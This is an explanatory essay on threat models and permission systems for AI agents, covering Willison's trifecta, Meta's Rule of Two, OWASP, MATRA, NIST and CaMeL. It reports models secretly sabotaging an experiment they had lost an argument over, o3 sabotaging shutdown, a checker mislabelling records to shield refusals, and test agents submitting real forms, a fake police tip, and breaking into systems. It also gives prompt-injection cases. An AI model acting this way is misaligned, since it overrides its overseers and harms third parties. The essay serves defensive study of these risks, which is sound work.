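A different scenario placed the agent in an AI company, where it had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although most sometimes stopped or changed the work without permission and said so.

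Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so the percentages can't rank the models or predict how often customers will meet such behaviour. The results do show that the perfect scores on the original test don't extend to every situation where an agent might act on its own judgement.

At least one comparable case has occurred outside the laboratory. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and one of the library's maintainers rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

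### Agents that exceed their instructions

Most of the agents that overstepped in 2026 were trying to finish a task, not to blackmail anyone. On 9 October Anthropic published a report on test agents that had run commands on other people's servers, submitted forms they should not have and got around restrictions on public data. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

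Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. One research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. After the copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form.

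In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it predicted that one more confirmation page would follow. Many users will give their assistant the same instruction ("fill this in, but don't send it"), and whether it works can depend on how well the model predicts what a button does.

HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports that an Anthropic agent submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website and that the department processed none of them.

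In one case, Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page with a form for information. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. According to the Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not expressly rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police had flagged the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in telling them about it unacceptable.

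How agents behave in tests doesn't directly show how a customer's assistant will behave. In July Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents, in which models broke into real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says that the models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that it adds to released products. They were also attempting break-ins because the exercise called for it, whereas a customer's request to book a dentist's appointment does not.

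Still, one of the October cases arose in everyday work, when a researcher at Anthropic was using Claude Mythos 5 and the model took data from a state agency's database without paying the fee. If a customer's assistant did this, the agency would have good reason to bill the customer. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic had already described Claude Opus 4.6 sending emails without permission in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* notes that OpenAI confirmed in September that its own agents had meddled with sites run by the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

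Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another measure, a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Cutting off access protects the public from agents being tested, but a mail assistant needs a connection to work, so its user can't be protected this way.

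Anthropic found two recurring faults in its earlier test incidents, neither of which requires a wish to hurt anyone. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

### Counting the agent as untrusted

A designer who lists the agent as an adversary can specify that it controls every tool the user has connected and knows whatever it has read. The designer can leave the agent's goal unspecified and assume the worst.

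Let *A* be the set of actions that the agent's delegated authority allows, *P*(*a*) the probability that it takes action *a*, and *h*(*a*) the harm that would follow. There are then two ways to measure the danger:

expected harm = Σ *P*(*a*) × *h*(*a*), summed over every *a* in *A*

worst case = the largest *h*(*a*) for any *a* in *A*

To calculate the expected harm, the designer needs to know how the model behaves, including in untested situations. The worst case depends only on what the agent can do, whether the cause is a stranger's email, a biased default, a misread button or a model that resists replacement. When a bank requires two employees to open a vault, it isn't accusing either of theft. A designer can likewise restrict an agent without deciding whether it has motives, so even Lanier, who held that agents exist only in their users' imagination, could have approved the restrictions.

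A threat model that treats an agent's failures as random errors underestimates the risk. Suppose that a set of restrictions blocks 999 of the thousand ways to do something forbidden. An agent that keeps trying different ways until it finishes its task will probably find the remaining one, while a program that makes random errors seldom will. Persistence alone is enough for this to happen, and developers train agents to be persistent because customers want their tasks finished.

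Several things that a trusting threat model counts as safeguards then lose that status:

| Safeguard | If the agent is trusted | If the agent is untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to ask before deleting | Prevents deletion | Makes deletion less likely |
| The agent's report of what it did | Evidence | A claim to compare with a log that the agent cannot edit |
| A filter for strangers' messages | Removes the main danger | Does nothing about harm prompted by the user's own files |
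| A second model that checks the first | An independent check | Another untrusted component |

Lynch and colleagues tested models as checkers by asking them to label records in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases when told that developers would use the "non-compliant" label to train such refusals away, but in only 3.3% of cases on the same records when told that the opposite label would count as the bad example.

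Models from other companies made far fewer such errors, but the records all concerned refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. Records on a different subject might have led a different model to make these errors. A checker is still useful, provided the designer doesn't treat its verdict as proof.

A designer who looked only at the worst case would never connect a mailbox, because the possible harm has no known limit. Probabilities still matter for deciding whether to grant access, and a model that tampered with the records once in 20 runs is a better candidate than one that did so every time. Once the user has granted access, the designer can use the worst case to decide which powers to limit first.

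The provider's own software usually keeps the logs, enforces the limits and displays the approval button. That is enough if the user distrusts only the model. If she also distrusts the provider, she needs some of these controls from companies that gain nothing from the agent's choices. For example, her bank can cap spending on her card, and the cap will hold even if the assistant and its provider both favor a purchase above it.

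## How do today's written threat models differ?

A designer who has listed the agent among the adversaries still has to decide what else belongs in the threat model. He can start from several published ones, which differ about what to protect and from whom. They range in length from a single sentence to pages of scoring grids.

### Two short rules

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns users against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A single mail tool can supply all three. A stranger can then send a message that gets the agent to collect private data and send it to them. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing.

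Willison doesn't trust filters to make the combination safe. Companies advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a later study that supports him. In it, 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

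Providers usually repair such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. That protects people who use the provider's product as supplied, but not those who connect tools from several companies themselves. The main advantage of Willison's rule is that these users can apply it without seeing any source code.

However, the rule covers only the theft of data. A message that gets the assistant to empty an inbox or pay a false shop 500 dollars doesn't steal any. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) fills most of this gap. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, it recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a session:

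- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting an email, moving an appointment and making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties may still run, but only with human supervision or another reliable check.

The dinner assistant has all three, so its designer would have to remove or restrict one:

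| Property restricted | What the designer would change | What the user would lose | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads mail only from people she trusts | Replies from a new restaurant | A message from a friend's stolen account |
| B | The assistant has no access to her mailbox, calendar or card | Almost everything she wanted it for | Nuisance to other people |
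| C | She approves each mail, calendar change and payment | Time | She approves something harmful without reading it |

Meta modeled its rule on one from Chromium, the project behind Google's browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the 2019 original, which lets programmers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Programmers can often switch to a safer language without the browser's users noticing, but an assistant's designer has no such easy choice because users want everything on Meta's list.

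Willison called the rule the best practical advice available, but he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can only change things in places like a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

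The rule still holds under this reply, but somebody has to decide which systems matter. Even a harmless-looking restaurant booking page can be one of them. If a planted instruction gets the assistant to book 20 tables for two, each with a no-show fee of $50 a person, the user could owe $2,000.

Persistent memory causes a different problem, because Meta's rule counts properties within a session and the agent's notes last beyond it. In Maloyan and Namiot's example of the daily health check, the agent saves a stranger's web address in a note and uses it days later. If the user makes her request in a new session, the agent may read only that request and its own notes, so the session appears to have only B and C. The designer could treat the notes as untrustworthy, but then almost every session of a mail assistant would have A.

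Evoke Security (2025), a security company's blog, objects that restricting C shifts the burden to the user. Meta concedes that the user may confirm a warning blindly. Meta also lists dangers that the rule doesn't address, including agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges, and it counts misinformation in the agent's answer as a less serious result of an attack. Such misinformation matters a good deal for a shopping agent, because a user who believes a shop's false claim that the 25-dollar kettle is out of production will approve the 48-dollar one.

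### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP (2025), an open community of security specialists, released a much broader Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December. More than 100 researchers, companies and other users contributed, and the reviewers included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list as built from real incidents.

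Sorted by the three causes of harm (compromise, misdirection and bad design), the entries might apply to a mail assistant like this:

| OWASP entry | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An invitation's title gets the assistant to leak the user's meetings | Compromised |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The assistant uses its calendar tool to cancel a whole Friday | Compromised or misdirected |
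| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | A stranger uses the assistant's access to reset mails to take over her accounts | Compromised and badly designed |
| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | A "morning news" skill forwards her mail | Compromised |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | A planted message gets the assistant to run a harmful command on her computer | Compromised |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | The assistant saves a false address for a colleague | Compromised |
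| 7. Insecure communication between agents | A stranger's agent poses as the restaurant's | Badly designed |
| 8. Cascading failures | A wrong date spreads from her calendar to her friends' assistants | Badly designed |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | The assistant persuades her to approve a false invoice | Compromised, then misdirected |
| 10. Rogue agents | The assistant pursues a hidden goal while appearing to do its work | Compromised, or none of the three |

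The catalogue covers several dangers that a short rule can easily miss, such as poisoned memory and harmful add-ons. Entry 9 is especially useful because it treats the user's approval as a target for attackers. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes attackers who use emotional manipulation or fake explanations to get a person to approve fraud.

Misdirection fits the list badly. The table places it only beside entries 2 and 9, whose names both suggest that somebody is exploiting something. A user who writes "clear my Friday" and loses her job interview has only been unclear. Entry 8 leaves more room for honest error. Auth0, a company that sells login software, summarises it as a single fault that spreads and grows across a network of agents. Such a fault needs no attacker, but an error that harms only one user still doesn't fit the entry, because it doesn't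 spread.

OWASP's general remedy is "least agency", which the security company Aikido describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency goes further than least privilege by also limiting how much the agent may do with its permissions before it checks back with the user.

Many contributors to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications sell security products. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches entries on the list with features of its own software. The contributors' commercial involvement favours risks that a company can sell protection against, though it doesn't make the entries wrong. No entry's name refers to a provider that earns more when its agent recommends a more expensive product.

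### Attack trees

OWASP's ten entries are the same for a bank and for an individual user. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts with the harm and works backwards to find which entries matter in a particular case. An analyst maps how data moves through the system and lists its assets. The analyst then asks the owner how bad it would be if each asset leaked, changed or became unavailable, and draws an attack tree for each serious outcome.

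An attack tree is a diagram with the harm at its root. Its branches show what has to happen for the harm to occur, and further branches show the ways each could happen. Van hamme and colleagues cite Bruce Schneier's 1999 description of the idea.

Their example is a developer who runs an online booking service and instructs OpenClaw through the chat app Telegram. The agent answers customers' mail and can query the database of bookings. One branch of the analysis concerns a malicious customer who wants other customers' records:

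- Harm: the customer obtains the records. Both of these must happen:
  - The agent follows his planted instruction, which can arrive in a support email.
  - The records leave the system. Any of these routes will do:
    - a web request from the command line
    - an email
    - an image address in the agent's Telegram reply, which the app fetches automatically

The analyst rates each route as low, moderate or high in two steps. He compares the attacker's skill with the skill the route requires, then combines the result with the chance that the route works despite the defences. The attacker will choose the easiest route, so the highest rating counts among alternatives. He also needs every required step to succeed, so the lowest rating counts among those:

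likelihood = min over the required steps of (max over the routes for that step)

risk = likelihood × impact

Low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3. A leak of customers' records has a high impact, so the calculation goes like this:

| | Default | With a sandbox | With a sandbox, approved recipients and cleaned replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the instruction | High | High | High |
| Records leave by web request | High | Low | Low |
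| Records leave by email | High | High | Low |
| Records leave by image address | High | High | Low |
| Easiest way out | High | High | Low |
| Likelihood of the whole attack | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Risk (likelihood × 3) | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The sandbox blocks the web request but doesn't lower the risk, because OpenClaw's mail tool runs outside it and Telegram still fetches images. The risk falls only when the developer also restricts who the agent may write to and strips web addresses that carry data from its replies. The agent remains just as easy to hijack, since it has to read customers' mail to do its job.

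A list of vulnerabilities would not have shown this, but the final risk score of 3 depends heavily on the judgement that the customer has little skill. Van hamme and colleagues also consider a competitor, whose skill they rate as moderate. By their grids, the same defences would leave the competitor with a moderate likelihood of success and the risk at 6. A customer with little skill could reach the same level by copying a message written by somebody more skilled. The Gemini study's ratings were similarly sensitive to a change in a single score.

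Taking the highest rating among the routes can also understate the risk. If each of three independent routes has a 30% chance of working, an attacker who tries all of them has about a 66% chance of success (1 − 0.7³). Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and advise analysts to look at all the open routes, not just the easiest.

Van hamme and colleagues' most useful addition is a risk that involves no attacker. In their example, a developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the "unpaid" condition, so it also cancels old bookings that customers have paid for, and the payment system tries to refund them. They score this risk at 6, or at 3 if the agent can only read the database.

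That repair would also prevent the agent from doing what the developer wanted, which was to cancel the unpaid bookings. They also suggest a check before the change becomes final, which would suit this task better. The score of 6 is questionable too. They rate the impact of accidental damage to the database as moderate, but they give each scenario the highest rating from any source, so the accident gets the attacker's rating of high. With its own moderate rating, the accident would score 4.

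The method is better for comparing defences than for ranking dangers. In the OpenClaw case, Van hamme and colleagues rated the impact of eight of the nine harms as high, so the impact ratings did little to distinguish them. The likelihoods came from expert judgement rather than measured attack success rates.

### NIST's questions and an outside answer

In a January 2026 request for information, NIST set out categories of risk and asked the public for remedies by 9 March. It concentrated on dangers that arise from the model and left aside those that agents share with other software, such as weak authentication. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but both kinds of danger can harm users. The stolen Muse token and the flaw in Muse's servers, for example, were both ordinary software faults.

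Two of NIST's questions cover topics that the short rules don't. One is how much progress developers have made on ways to undo an agent's unwanted actions. The other is what risks arise when an agent deals with people who aren't using it, such as the user's friends who receive its mail.

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance, help people share information and promote standards. People who answer a request about security are likely to think security is a problem, so their agreement is weak evidence of how often agents fail.

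One response came from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on large-scale risks from advanced AI. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, groups the threats into five categories:

- hostile text that changes an agent's behaviour without changing its code
- the wide range of actions open to whoever controls the agent
- credentials that are too broad and last too long
- an agent that pursues its own goals through actions it has permission to take
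- groups of agents that together do things nobody designed them to do

Mallah's point about credentials applies most strongly to personal assistants. Agents often keep broad access to accounts indefinitely, he notes, so an attacker who compromises an agent gets every account it can reach. He wants permissions to expire unless the user renews them. He also wants a single screen where the user can stop the agent, revoke its access and review what it did.

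Mallah also wants designers to separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, and to require human authorisation for the second kind. A user can move a meeting back, for example, but can't recall a letter once its recipient has read it. A second model could help supervise the agent, but only as a further check behind fixed controls, which the agent cannot deceive because they do not reason.

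His evidence for treating agents as adversaries is less directly relevant. He cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100, and he wants guidelines to treat such findings as a baseline. Like the blackmail experiments, these tests can't show how often a user's mail assistant will do something similar, but they support his advice to treat agents as untrusted until someone verifies them.

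Mallah thinks that people with no commercial interest in an agent should assess its risks. Few other proposals in these models take the provider's interests into account. He also wants the law to make clear that the people and organisations behind an agent are liable for the harm it does, which would give a stranger harmed by the agent somebody to sue.

### The models applied to one assistant

The mail, calendar and payment assistant would look different under each approach:

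| Model | Assets | Adversaries | Remedies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rules (Willison and Meta) | For Willison, her private mail and calendar; for Meta, also her card and anything the assistant can change | Anyone whose text the assistant reads | Leave out one property, or approve mails, calendar changes and payments | Most honest errors; harm to friends, unless it starts with an attack; the provider's commissions |
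| OWASP's catalogue | The assistant's goals, tools, permissions and memory | Strangers, publishers of skills, other agents and the assistant itself | Least agency and a defence for each entry | Unclear requests; which entries matter most to her; the provider's commissions |
| MATRA's risk assessment | Mail, calendar, money and contacts, each rated by the harm of losing it | Anyone with a motive and a way in, plus accidents | Defences at the points where the tree shows an open route | Harm to others that costs her nothing; the provider, unless the analyst adds it |
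| NIST's request, with Mallah's response | The confidentiality, integrity and availability of whatever the assistant can reach | Authors of hostile data, planters of backdoors, and models that misbehave unprompted | NIST asks for proposals; Mallah suggests expiring permissions and approval of irreversible actions | Ordinary software faults, in NIST's request; the provider's commissions |

MATRA deals best with honest mistakes. An analyst can list misunderstanding a request such as "clear my Friday" as an accident and add a check before the assistant cancels anything. Meta's rule might require the same check, but only because the assistant also reads strangers' mail. If it read mail only from people the user trusted, the rule would let it cancel the user's Friday interview without asking.

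Harm to people other than the user is harder to fit into a threat model. If a friend tells the user in a letter that he is ill, and the assistant forwards the letter to their book club, the user may lose only some goodwill, but the friend loses his privacy. Van hamme and colleagues list the booking service's customers as an asset, because a hijacked agent could send them fraudulent messages, but they rate the harm by its effect on the developer's business. They also leave privacy modelling for separate work. An analyst could correct for this by also rating each harm from the affected person's point of view. The friend would probably rate the harm from the leaked letter as high even if the user rated it as low. In 1996 Goldschlag and colleagues had already sorted dangers by who would suffer from them.

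The largest omission from these threat models is the provider's own interests. Suppose the provider earns a commission on the 48-dollar kettle and has instructed the assistant to favour it. Meta's diagram describes untrustworthy input as data written by outsiders, which excludes the provider's instructions. The bias isn't hostile data in NIST's sense either, and it isn't necessarily a backdoor, because it can affect every purchase without a hidden signal.

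MATRA's general list of adversaries, which comes from an older NIST guide, includes suppliers, so a MATRA analysis could cover the model's provider. In the OpenClaw case, the analysts chose a customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents, and didn't consider the provider.

This gap exists because the companies involved have little reason to list themselves as adversaries. Meta sells its own agent, OWASP's contributors include Amazon Web Services, and MATRA's analyst gets his ratings from the business that deploys the agent. Willison has no such conflict and writes for users, but his rule wouldn't catch the 48-dollar kettle either, because nobody steals any data.

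## Can narrower permissions contain the damage?

Most of these threat models include advice to designers to give an agent less access. This is hard today because the services an agent connects to usually offer only broad permissions.

When the user connects the dinner assistant to her calendar, she approves one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as "view events" or "edit events". The calendar service then issues a token that carries those scopes, and the assistant sends it with every request. The service checks that the scopes cover the request, but it has no record of what the user asked the assistant to do. A token for editing events works on every event in the calendar, for any purpose, until it expires or somebody revokes it.

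*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) illustrates the problem with a request to find room on a calendar for a meeting. The assistant needs to read a week of events and perhaps add one. If its scope covers all editing, it can also make room by deleting an appointment, using a valid token and with no attacker involved.

### Permission to read June

AC4A ("access control for agents") is a prototype that checks each request before it reaches the application. It treats the agent as untrusted and handles a hijacked agent the same way as a confused one.

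A permission in AC4A has two parts, a resource and an action. Resources form a tree. A calendar's tree might run from years to months to days, so that permission for June covers every day in June. The application's developer chooses the actions, which are usually read, create and write. When the agent makes a request, three things happen:

1. A function supplied by the application works out which permissions the request needs.
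2. AC4A subtracts whatever the user has already granted for the same action.
3. If nothing remains, the request goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A blocks it and shows the user what is missing.

If the agent asks to read events from 1 January to 15 February and the user has granted only January, the first half of February remains and AC4A blocks the whole request. For a meeting in June, the results would look like this:

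| What the agent tries | Token for all editing | "Read June" | "Read June" and "create on 29 June" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read June's events | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read July's events | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Add a meeting on 29 June | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Delete an appointment on 29 June | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

With the last pair of permissions, the agent can find a free hour and book it but can't delete anything. To move an appointment, however, it needs the write action, which by the usual convention also covers deletion. A developer can define a separate delete action, but only if they anticipate the need for one. Sharma and Grossman also point out that permissions last until the user removes them. An agent allowed to change one event could later delete a different event on the same date.

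Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A in two demonstrations, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked requests that the user had not authorised and allowed them once she had. The researchers triggered many of the forbidden requests by hand, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism can work but don't measure how often attacks would succeed or how often AC4A would hinder an ordinary user.

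Sharma and Grossman think the most serious practical limit is that somebody must write and maintain the function that matches requests to permissions. Their own calendar example shows how easy it is to make a mistake. The function picks the action from words in the command's name. "Add" means create, "edit" means write, and any name without a word on its short lists counts as read. "Delete" is not on the lists, so if a calendar had a command called "delete_event" that took the same details, an agent with permission to read could use it to delete appointments.

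On web pages, AC4A hides listed elements that the agent has no permission to see, but leaves unlisted elements visible. Leaving them visible makes it practical to cover a page with thousands of elements, but it is the opposite of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

### Passing authority to another agent

An assistant may hand part of a job to a second agent, which then needs some of the user's authority. Existing token standards can record this chain of delegation, but Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, objects that they neither reduce the authority at each step, nor forbid dangerous combinations of permitted actions, nor account for what the agent has already done.

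Muruaga describes an agent's authority as a set of four lists, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). These are the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not make. When one agent delegates to another, software outside the model combines the first agent's authority with the limits of the second agent's role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

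The second agent gets only what both lists allow, as under Telescript's permits, and every prohibition from either side applies. Here is a hypothetical case in which the dinner assistant delegates to a booking agent:

| | Dinner assistant | Booking agent's role | What the booking agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Mailbox, calendar, restaurant site, card | Restaurant site, card | Restaurant site, card |
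| Actions | Read, send, book, pay | Read, book, pay, cancel | Read, book, pay |
| Data | Personal, payment, public | Payment, public | Payment, public |
| Forbidden combinations | Read, then send outside | Change a payee, then pay | Both |

A hijacked booking agent could still misuse the card but could not reach the mailbox. Muruaga proves that authority never grows along a chain of delegation, though it may stay the same if nobody has written a narrower role.

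The forbidden combinations address the problem that Goldschlag and colleagues noticed in 1996, that harmless permissions can be dangerous together. To test them, Muruaga simulated a completely hijacked model on AgentDojo tasks by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one:

| Attacker's aim | Success without the checks | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Send data or money out | 75% to 100% | 0% |
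| Delete something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Change something | 90.5% | 12.1% |

In separate runs, the checks also reduced the agent's task completion by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when Muruaga simulated a person approving the riskier actions.

Eighteen attacks got through. In 12 of them, the attacker added a calendar event while the agent was doing a task that allowed calendar changes. Muruaga's checks work on types of action, so they could not distinguish the attacker's event from the user's. In another test set, 60.4% of the attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded for a similar reason.

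The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from it, the success rate for data theft in that second test set rose from zero to 39.9%. An attacker can also split a forbidden pair of actions across two sessions, because the record of past actions resets with each session. This is a serious weakness for an assistant with persistent memory.

A designer would want to stop a mail assistant from reading private mail and then sending something to an outsider, but answering an email requires both actions. Muruaga lets a declared task lift the ban on a pair of actions if the task needs both. A request to answer a client would therefore lift the ban just when a malicious email from that client could take advantage of the exception. Bans on longer sequences stay in force, but they don't help if an attack needs only reading and sending.

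### Separating the plan from the mail

To allow replies but stop leaks, a system has to track where each value came from and who may receive it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes such a system, called CaMeL. It builds on the design in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which one model plans and uses tools while another reads strangers' text and has no tools.

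Suppose the user writes "Send Ben the lease he asked for. His address is in his last mail." Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the stages that such a request would go through:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no mail. It writes a short program: fetch Ben's last mail, find his address in it, fetch the lease, and send the lease to that address.
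2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the mail and attaches labels that record its source and who may read it.
3. The reading model extracts the address. It has no tools, and the program accepts only an email address from it. The interpreter stores the address with labels derived from the mail's.
4. The interpreter fetches the lease, which has its own labels.
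5. Before the lease goes out, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels. If the address belongs to somebody the user trusts with the lease, the interpreter sends it. If not, it refuses or asks her.

If Ben's mail contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the reading model cannot forward anything and the planning model never receives the instruction.

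A planted address is more dangerous, because the reading model may return it in place of Ben's. The program would then follow the steps the user wanted but send her lease to a thief. Willison says he did not notice this flaw in his original design until Debenedetti and colleagues pointed it out. CaMeL's policy should catch the planted address at the last stage.

However, the policy cannot distinguish a thief's address from a new address that Ben really wrote in his mail, because both come from the same source and neither is on the user's list. The user therefore has to decide, or the lease stays where it is.

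Some requests don't suit this design. If the user says "do whatever Ben asks in his mail", the planning model can't write the steps without reading the mail, which the design forbids.

### How much work still gets done?

CaMeL's creators wrote that their approach "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests support that claim much better for security than for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports a run of CaMeL on all 629 AgentDojo attacks and 97 ordinary tasks. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks (29.9%), compared with 59 for the rival system.

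A competitor has no reason to get the best out of CaMeL, and this one had to adapt the software to run its test. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, also found a large drop in performance. CaMeL's task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks halved when they switched on its policy checks.

*SPA*, a similar system, helps to explain where the usefulness goes. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, ran it with and without label checks, keeping the fixed plan in both cases:

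| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan only | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Fixed plan and label checks | 0% | 29.0% |

Of 949 attacks, the checks prevented four that would otherwise have succeeded, and they lowered task completion by 24 percentage points. They stopped about half of all runs before the plan could start, usually because the plan would have passed information from outside to a tool that required trusted input. Paying a bill is a typical example, since the payee's details have to come from the bill.

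The test contains few attacks of the kind the label checks are meant to stop, which supply false values, such as a thief's account number on a genuine-looking invoice. Most of its attacks plant instructions, which the fixed plan already stops. The figures may therefore understate the benefits of the label checks, which look too small here to justify the drawbacks.

Girrens and Wang also extend the protection to persistent memory. If the agent saves an invoice on Monday and the user asks it on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday", the planning model receives only a description of what the agent saved, and the invoice keeps its label as outside information. The same rule would help with Maloyan and Namiot's health check, because the stranger's web address would still have its label when the agent read it from its notes.

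Narrower permissions may reduce an agent's usefulness less as models improve. Girrens and Wang used GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested an extension of CaMeL with five models and found that stronger models generally lost less usefulness. A better planner can find a way to do the job within the rules, but it doesn't make a stranger's invoice any safer to trust.

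An agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking needs a much more elaborate plan, because the planning model must prepare for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write many branches in advance, about half of which the agent never used on a given run. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

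### Leaks in the labels

An attacker can still influence which branch of a fixed plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies help little here, because a click on a point on the screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

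Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no additional policies, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database of applicants. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

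The proposed remedy is to send the instruction and the outside data separately, so the next planning model receives only the instruction. In tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never when the instruction and data were also sent separately. Protecting the agents individually stopped nearly all of these attacks, although it guaranteed nothing about the system as a whole.

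Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak in CaMeL. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL updates labels only for the steps it runs, so if the balance is high and the program skips the change, the marker stays labeled public even though it reveals that the balance is high. A later step can then send the marker to anyone.

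A stranger's mail shouldn't be able to make the planning model write such a program, so this leak probably matters less for a mail assistant than a false address. It still undermines the idea that labels give a guarantee. Garby and colleagues offer an alternative with a computer-checked mathematical proof. On the banking tasks, their system resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without CaMeL's policies.

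Researchers disagree about what to do when a check rejects a plan. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before any tool runs, then tell the planning model what was wrong so that it can try again, which could recover some of the lost usefulness. Girrens and Wang allow only one attempt, because a model that gets feedback could keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed. Which approach is better depends on how complete the rules are. If they cover every danger, a plan that passes on the fifth attempt is as safe as one that passes on the first.

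### What permissions cannot prevent

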